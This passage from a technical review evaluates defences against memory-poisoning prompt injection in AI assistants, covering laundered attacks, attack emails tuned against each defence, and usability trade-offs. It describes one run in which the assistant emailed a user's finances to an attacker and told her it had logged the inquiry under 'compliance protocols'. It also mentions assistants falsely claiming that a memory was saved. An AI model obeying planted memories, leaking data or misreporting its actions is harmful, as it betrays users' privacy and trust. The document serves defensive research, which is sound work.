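| Two that share the same data, counted separately | Two | 67% |
| Two that share the same data, counted as one | Two | 0% |
| Two with separate data | Three | 0% |

The harness can count related sources as one only if someone has recorded that they are related. The sources' names, owners and security certificates may not show the relationship.

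An attacker can also try to reuse an approval that the user gave to something else. If the passenger has confirmed the airline's real number, a poorly designed harness might apply that confirmation to any entry about the airline. PPMF requires the confirmation to match the exact target of the action. Xu and colleagues tested this with 100 constructed cases, half of them malicious, involving aliases, partial matches and unrelated confirmations. PPMF refused all the malicious actions and allowed all the confirmed ones. These cases tested the matching code and did not include an attacker who adapts to the defense.

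### Louck's benchmark of five defence types

Louck compared TMA-NM with three other kinds of defence and with no defence, on eight models from six companies. In each trial, a planted memory pushed the agent towards a consequential action such as a payment. The attacker either stored the memory directly or laundered it through the agent's own summary, a trusted tool or manufactured agreement. Each of the four routes had 192 trials per defence, 24 for each model. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, with the laundered figure averaged over the three laundering routes.

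| Defence type | How Louck's version decides | Direct attacks | Laundered attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Allows every action | 84% | 68% |
| Content scoring | Allows the action if a supporting entry looks harmless or two entries agree | 0% | 68% |
| Derivation tracking | Refuses if a link to an untrusted source survives, and otherwise allows | 0% | 47% |
| Value tracking within one session | Trusts everything already in memory | 84% | 68% |
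| TMA-NM | Uses the origin recorded at storage and passes it to derived entries | 0% | 0% |

All five allowed every legitimate action that had independent support. For TMA-NM, the 95% confidence interval on each route runs from zero to 2.0%.

The 68% figure is the same as the rate with no defence because it measures how often the models attempted the harmful action, and two of the defences let every attempt through. That outcome and TMA-NM's zeros both follow from the rules in the second column.

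Louck's versions of the rival rules don't always match the systems they represent. The value-tracking version stands in for CaMeL and FIDES but treats all stored memory as trusted. That fairly models a product that loses its labels when it saves a note, but it doesn't test either system with a strict memory policy, which would have kept the planted value out of memory. Xu and colleagues didn't run CaMeL or FIDES either.

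The derivation-tracking version represents MemLineage. Louck assumes that summarising an entry breaks its link to the source, but in MemLineage's main tests every entry in the context passed on its label at full strength, so a summary should have kept the link. The 47% figure better fits the version in which a second model estimates the links.

Louck's evidence against content filters is stronger, because a real model made the decisions. In a separate test with three models, he asked each model to score each memory for maliciousness and varied the score at which the harness blocked it. The test included 81 laundered attacks and 27 legitimate actions.

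| Blocking threshold (lower is stricter) | Legitimate actions allowed | Laundered attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 33.3% | 3.7% |
| 20 | 85.2% | 18.5% |
| 50 | 88.9% | 22.2% |
| 75 | 100% | 25.9% |
| 100 | 100% | 55.6% |

No threshold stopped the attacks while leaving the assistant useful. How well the filter worked also depended heavily on the model it used. In a larger study of direct attacks on all eight models, the filter based on gpt-5-chat flagged nothing, so attacks succeeded as often as with no defence. Across the eight models, 6.5% of blatant attacks and 12.2% of disguised ones got past the filter. Adding false claims of verification to the planted text raised the figure only slightly, to 12.9%.

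Louck and Xu et al. each tested their own defences, mostly on tasks they had built or adapted. When Li and colleagues implemented Louck's rule for their SAFE-Mem comparison, 2.7% of attacks still succeeded on GPT-5.6-terra, which suggests that the zero attack success rates won't transfer exactly to other tests.

The evidence that the attacks themselves work outside simulations is better. Pulipaka and colleagues tried some of their attacks by hand on the public web versions of three assistants. ChatGPT stored the false memory in 24 of 25 cases, Claude in 24 of 25 and Kimi in 22 of 25. They had chosen attacks that already worked in the laboratory, so these rates are higher than a random selection would give.

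### Routes against rules

In the table, a rule holds if the planted text doesn't become a trusted memory. Value tracking means CaMeL or FIDES with a strict memory policy. The low-integrity tier stores a label with every entry.

| Route | Content filter | Session write block | Value tracking | Low-integrity tier | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User clicks a link or pastes text | May catch it | Fails, unless the flag is already set | Fails | Fails | Label the text by how it entered the input box |
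| User retypes the text | May catch it | Fails, unless the flag is already set | Fails | Fails | Check the claim against an independent record |
| Trigger waits for a later turn | May catch it | Holds | Holds if the planner can't read earlier answers that quote the source | Holds | Keep the flag until the session ends |
| Old chat reloads without its label | May catch it | Fails | Fails if the planner reads the old chat | Fails | Store the flag with the chat, and treat unlabelled chats as tainted |
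| Model rewrites the text | Often fails | Holds | Holds | Holds if the harness copies the label, may fail if a model estimates it | Record the origin before any rewriting |
| Trusted tool repeats the text in a later session | Often fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Taint the record when the assistant creates it, or distrust the tool's free-text fields |
| Attacker plants several matching claims | Fails if it rewards agreement | Holds | Holds | Holds if untrusted entries can't support each other | Count only independent trusted sources |

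## How much usefulness the rules cost

A session flag keeps the fraudster's hotline out of memory however it is worded, but it also keeps out the passenger's seat preference. Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on how often people want the assistant to remember something after it has read outside text in the same session. Das and colleagues provide the most detailed measurements, having tested the same defences against attacks and on ordinary tasks. The AgentDojo scores for CaMeL and FIDES can't replace these measurements because AgentDojo has no persistent memory.

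### How the benchmark attacks the assistant

The benchmark's email assistant works on a simulated mailbox. The attacker controls an incoming email's sender name, subject and body, and knows the developer's instructions and the memory design in use.

The comparison of defences uses the longest delay, 100 harmless sessions between the malicious email and the trigger. The trigger is the user bringing up finance, health, legal matters, tax or identity documents, and the attack succeeds if the assistant then emails her details to the attacker. In one published run, the email was disguised as a notice about the assistant's capabilities. When the user later asked for help presenting her company's finances, the assistant forwarded her whole message to the attacker, told her it had logged the inquiry under "compliance protocols", and then gave her a page of sensible advice.

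A language model wrote variants of the attack emails, and the researchers' software ran each one against the assistant. A second model graded the result from 1 to 10 and explained what had gone wrong, and better variants replaced weaker ones. The researchers ran this search separately for each combination of topic, memory design and defence, so every defence faced emails written to beat it. They then put the best email from one practice conversation into four new conversations with different names and wording.

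The test set has 20 cases, with four conversations on each of five topics. To measure how long an attack survives, the researchers ran each case three times, so each figure is based on 60 runs. The comparison of defences may be based on only 20, because every rate it gives for a single topic is a multiple of 25%, which is what one run of each conversation would produce. If so, a reported 5% is one attack out of 20, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 24%.

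The order of the harmless sessions also had a large effect on the attack success rate. Across 20 shuffles, the rate had a standard deviation of 43% with retrieval over past conversations and 33% with a running history. A gap of 5 or 10 points between two defences is therefore weak evidence that one works better.

### Attack success under each defence

Each cell gives the attack success rate in per cent, first for Gemini 3.1 Pro, then GPT-5-mini. A dash marks a combination the researchers considered undefined.

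| Defence | Explicit list | Automatic extraction (Mem0) | Retrieval over past conversations | Running history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85 / 15 | 80 / 85 | 85 / 80 | 100 / 60 |
| Write block | 0 / 0 | 5 / 0 | 5 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| User's messages only | – | 10 / 0 | 5 / 0 | 5 / 0 |
| 80-character limit | 85 / 0 | 20 / 0 | 30 / 15 | – |
| Four-clause policy | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

The three rules based on origin all hold attacks to 10% or less, which the length limit doesn't manage on Gemini.

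Das and colleagues tested the larger GPT-5 with emails tuned on GPT-5-mini, because running the search against GPT-5 itself would have cost too much. These emails worked 70% of the time with retrieval, 35% with a running history, 5% with an explicit list, and never with Mem0. The researchers expect emails tuned on GPT-5 to work more often.

The few attacks on Gemini that got past the write block may have come from the malicious email still in the inbox. But in the appendix, the failures are in the identity cases with Mem0 and the finance cases with retrieval, whereas the assistant with no memory failed only in the health cases. One failure in 20 is too little evidence to be sure.

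### Seven kinds of task

The researchers measured usefulness on seven kinds of task they defined, with no attack present. The kinds differ in what the assistant has to remember, whether it opens the inbox and whether it sends anything. The table gives the percentage of tasks that Gemini 3.1 Pro completed using retrieval over past conversations.

| What the user wants | No defence | Write block | User's messages only | Four-clause policy |
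|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall a fact from an ordinary chat, such as her manager's name | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Recall the assistant's own advice, such as which plant it suggested | 95 | 95 | 25 | 95 |
| Recall a fact from long ago, after about a million tokens of other text | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Recall a fact from a session that had opened the inbox | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Answer an email with words she dictates | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
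| Answer an email using a fact from an inbox session, such as her consulting rate | 95 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Answer an email using a fact from an ordinary chat, such as her study hours | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| **Arithmetic mean** | 99 | 71 | 89 | 71 |
| **Harmonic mean** | 99 | 0 | 70 | 0 |

If *u*₁ to *u*₇ are the seven scores, the two averages are

*A* = (*u*₁ + … + *u*₇) / 7

*H* = 7 / (1/*u*₁ + … + 1/*u*₇)

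The arithmetic mean *A* is the overall share of capability that survives. The harmonic mean *H* falls towards zero if any score does, so it shows which defences completely break some kind of task. Storing only the user's messages leaves six scores at 100 and one at 25, which gives *H* = 7 / (0.06 + 0.04) = 70.

The write block lowers the average score across the seven kinds of task from 99 to 71. The whole drop comes from two kinds, whose scores fall from 100 and 95 to zero. The scores for the other five don't change.

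The harmonic mean is a fairly coarse measure. It is 0 for both the write block and the four-clause policy, although they cause different failures. It is also 0 for Gemini with a running history and no defence, because old text has left the context window before the user asks about it. Gemini's 70 with user-only storage depends on the quarter of advice tasks it still completed. GPT-5-mini completed none of them under the same rule, so its harmonic mean is 0, even though its arithmetic mean is 84.

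The write block reduces usefulness by roughly the same amount in other designs. Gemini's arithmetic mean falls from 74 to 54 with an explicit list, from 94 to 66 with Mem0 and from 86 to 57 with a running history. Retrieval with user-only storage scores 89 with 5% of attacks succeeding, while an undefended explicit list scores only 74 with 85% succeeding. Developers who can change the memory design may gain more by doing so than they would lose from any of these defences.

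The more usual measure, how often the assistant still finishes the user's task while under attack, would have shown almost none of this loss. With retrieval, that rate fell from 90% with no defence to 87.5% with the write block, because the task in the final session seldom needs anything the block refused to store.

### The write block mostly loses the user's own words

In the researchers' example of an inbox session, the user states an event's budget after the assistant has opened her mail, and later asks what budget *she said* the event had. The scores support the view that such facts come from the user. Storing only her messages gets 100% on both kinds of task that fail under the write block, which would hardly be possible if the answers were in the emails.

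So the 28-point drop comes from losing things like the seat preference. The benchmark doesn't seem to include tasks that depend on a fact found only in an email, like the departure time. A rule that blocks such facts therefore loses no points for doing so, and user-only storage looks more useful than it would be to the airline passenger, who asked for the departure time to be saved.

A combined rule could avoid most of the measured loss. The harness would store everything from sessions that have read nothing untrusted, and only the user's messages from the rest. Based on the scores for each kind of task, this should keep the score for the assistant's advice at 95% and both kinds of inbox task near 100%, for a mean of about 99%, the same as with no defence. Attacks should succeed about as often as under user-only storage. Das and colleagues didn't test the combination, so these are only estimates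 from their results. The rule would still lose the departure time and any advice the assistant gave after opening the inbox. It also needs a memory design in which ordinary code can pick out the user's messages, which rules out an explicit list.

One score for the four-clause policy looks too high. Answering an email with a fact from an ordinary chat means opening the inbox and then sending a message, which the policy forbids. Based on the researchers' description of the task, the policy should block it. Yet in all four memory designs, Gemini scored the same with the policy as with no defence. Perhaps the assistant often sent the message without reading the inbox first. The programming error that Jiang and colleagues found when they tested this policy might also explain the score. If the policy had blocked these tasks, its mean score with retrieval would be 56 instead of 71.

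### Two users with different habits

A plain average treats all seven kinds of task as equally common, and no real user works like that. If *w*ᵢ is the share of a user's tasks that are of kind *i*, and a defence changes the score from *u*ᵢ to *v*ᵢ, her loss is

*L* = Σ *w*ᵢ (*u*ᵢ − *v*ᵢ)

Das and colleagues made up three profiles of this sort. In the one for a user who mostly chats, 4% of tasks involve recalling something from an inbox session and another 4% involve using such a fact in a reply. For a user who works from the inbox, the shares are 15% and 12%. With Gemini and retrieval, the write block costs them

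chat user: 0.04 × 100 + 0.04 × 95 = 7.8 points

inbox user: 0.15 × 100 + 0.12 × 95 = 26.4 points

The same calculation for the other rules, with the researchers' middle profile added, gives these losses:

| Rule | Mostly chats | Balanced | Works from the inbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write block | 7.8 | 17.6 | 26.4 |
| User's messages only | 12.4 | 5.2 | 9.2 |
| Four-clause policy | 8.8 | 15.6 | 26.4 |

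The ranking changes with the user. Someone who mostly chats asks fairly often what the assistant recommended last month, so user-only storage hurts her more than the write block does. The researchers reach the same conclusion from their own plots: retrieval with the write block is the best combination for the chat profile, and retrieval with user-only storage is best for the other two. On these scores, the write block is the cheaper of the two whenever

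100 × (*w* for both inbox-memory tasks) < 70 × (*w* for recalling advice)

or when the inbox-memory tasks are less than 0.7 times as common as requests for old advice.

The four-clause policy reduces usefulness about as much as the write block and has a lower attack success rate. But that rate counts only attacks that send private data by email, and the policy doesn't keep the false hotline out of the assistant's answers.

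The weights are guesses, as the researchers acknowledge. All three profiles give 30% to 45% of the weight to recalling facts from long ago, a task that none of the three rules affects with this model and memory design. Including it makes every loss in the table smaller. Without it, and with the other weights scaled up to total 100%, the inbox user's loss from the write block would be about 38 points.

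### What is known about real use

Das and colleagues looked for real data to replace the guesses but gave up. LongMemEval, a set of 500 questions for testing long-term memory, reflects what its designers wanted to cover rather than what people ask. A study of an older corpus of office email found that people replied to about 38% of messages, but they were writing to each other without an assistant. Combining the two sources would also have required assuming that memory tasks and email tasks occur independently, which is doubtful because "reply with what we discussed last week" is a natural request that involves both.

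There seem to be no public figures on how often assistant sessions open web pages, files or email, or on how many memories an assistant saves afterward, which is the number a designer would need most.

Two studies come closer, using ChatGPT histories that people donated for research. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 saved memories from 80 people, mostly in the United States and Europe, and found that ChatGPT had saved 96% of them without an explicit request. In conversations that produced memories, about one user message in eleven led to one. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) studied 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan and found that ChatGPT had saved over 95% of entries without a request.

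Both studies detected requests by searching the user's message for words such as "remember" or "save", so they could easily miss a request such as "from now on, book me aisle seats". Even so, users probably request only a small share of memory writes. If so, most of the writes a block refuses would be notes the user never knew about. Users might prefer to lose some of these, since Zaman and Hoque found that ChatGPT's memory recorded passing symptoms as lasting diagnoses.

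Neither study reports how many memories came from the user's own words. Dash and colleagues judged 84% of entries to be directly grounded in the user's context, but they present this as a measure of how faithfully the memories represent the conversations. Someone else may have written the underlying text, since a user can paste an airline's email into her own message. Both studies also rely on entries that ChatGPT's memory tool made during a chat, so they can't show what a background process would extract.

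An assistant's developer could measure the missing number, the share of memory writes the block would refuse, without refusing any. The harness would set the session flag as usual, let every write through, and count the ones it would have refused. If *p* is the share of memory writes that occur in sessions with untrusted content, and *q* is the share of those that come after the first untrusted read, the block refuses *p* × *q* of all writes. For an assistant that opens the inbox at the start of every session, *p* and *q* are both close to 1, so the block would refuse nearly all memory writes.

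### Costs and savings that the scores leave out

The scoring measures only whether a later session recalls the fact. A response gets zero whether the assistant tells the user that her preference wasn't saved or falsely claims that it was. In practice the false claim is much worse for her, because it gives her no reason to repeat the preference.

The rule also blocks updates and deletions, which can be worse than leaving the memory empty. Suppose the passenger changes her seat preference from aisle to window while her inbox is open. The old entry stays, and next month the assistant books an aisle seat without checking with her. The harness also blocks the deletion if she asks the assistant to forget an old address or a medical detail. The seven kinds of task don't cover either case.

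People would adapt to the rule, so the scores overstate how much usefulness they would lose. A user who knows the rule can state her preferences before opening her mail, or keep a separate chat for things she wants remembered, and she then loses much less than 28 points. But the scores leave out the inconvenience of planning her work around a security rule and of using a fresh chat that lacks the context of her earlier conversation.

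When the rules stop the assistant from saving a preference, the user may mention it again in an untainted session, where the assistant can save it. If the user mentions the preference on *n* separate occasions, and each session has probability *t* of already being tainted, the assistant never saves it with probability *t*ⁿ, assuming the occasions are independent. With *t* = 0.5 and three mentions, that is 12.5%. The benchmark gives each fact only one chance, so it doesn't measure this recovery. Repetition doesn't help the inbox user much, since her *t* is close to 1, and it doesn't help anyone with a fact they mention once.

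Confirmations can recover much of the remaining lost usefulness, but they take the user's attention. Under the four-clause policy, a blocked email would go out if the user approved it, so a score of 0 can include tasks that needed only one click as well as tasks that were impossible. A user who sees as many requests as PerMIT's gate produced may look for the setting that turns them off.

### Whether to accept the loss

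The case for accepting it starts from how different the two kinds of error are. A lost seat preference costs a sentence of typing if the user knows about it. A planted memory can sit unnoticed through 100 sessions and then send a stranger her bank details. The trade can be written as a break-even condition. Let *a* be the share of inbox sessions that contain an attack, *s* the reduction in the attack success rate, *h* the harm from a successful attack, and *c* the cost of the memories that the block discards in one inbox session. Ignoring everything else, the block is worth having if

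*a* × *s* × *h* > *c*

For Gemini with retrieval, *s* is 0.80. Suppose that clearing up a fraud takes 40 hours and that the block adds one minute of retyping per session. The block then saves time overall if more than about one inbox session in 1,900 contains an attack. If refusals are silent and users lose an hour per session to missing memories, the threshold rises to one in 32. These times are invented, but they show how much the result depends on clearly telling users when a write is refused. Nobody has published a good estimate of *a*. Microsoft's count of promotional prompts, for instance, doesn't give a rate per session. The value of *s* is also generous, because it comes from attacks that a search program had tuned to this assistant.

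The main objection to the write block is that the loss of usefulness is avoidable. Most of the loss the benchmark measures comes from blocking the user's own words, which never needed blocking. With retrieval, user-only storage has the same 5% attack rate on Gemini as the write block and keeps 18 more points of average usefulness. The combined rule might keep nearly all the usefulness that the seven kinds of task measure. A designer whose harness can reliably separate what the user typed from everything else has little reason to discard both. Li and colleagues' results with sentence-level labels suggest the same.

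User-only storage doesn't work for the explicit list, so the write block is still the simplest rule there that keeps the hotline out of storage. For someone who rarely opens her inbox through the assistant, losing a few points seems acceptable. The block is much harder to justify in an assistant used mainly for reading mail, because its users would lose most of their memory feature. Value tracking, or a few typed fields for the facts that matter to them, would probably serve them better.
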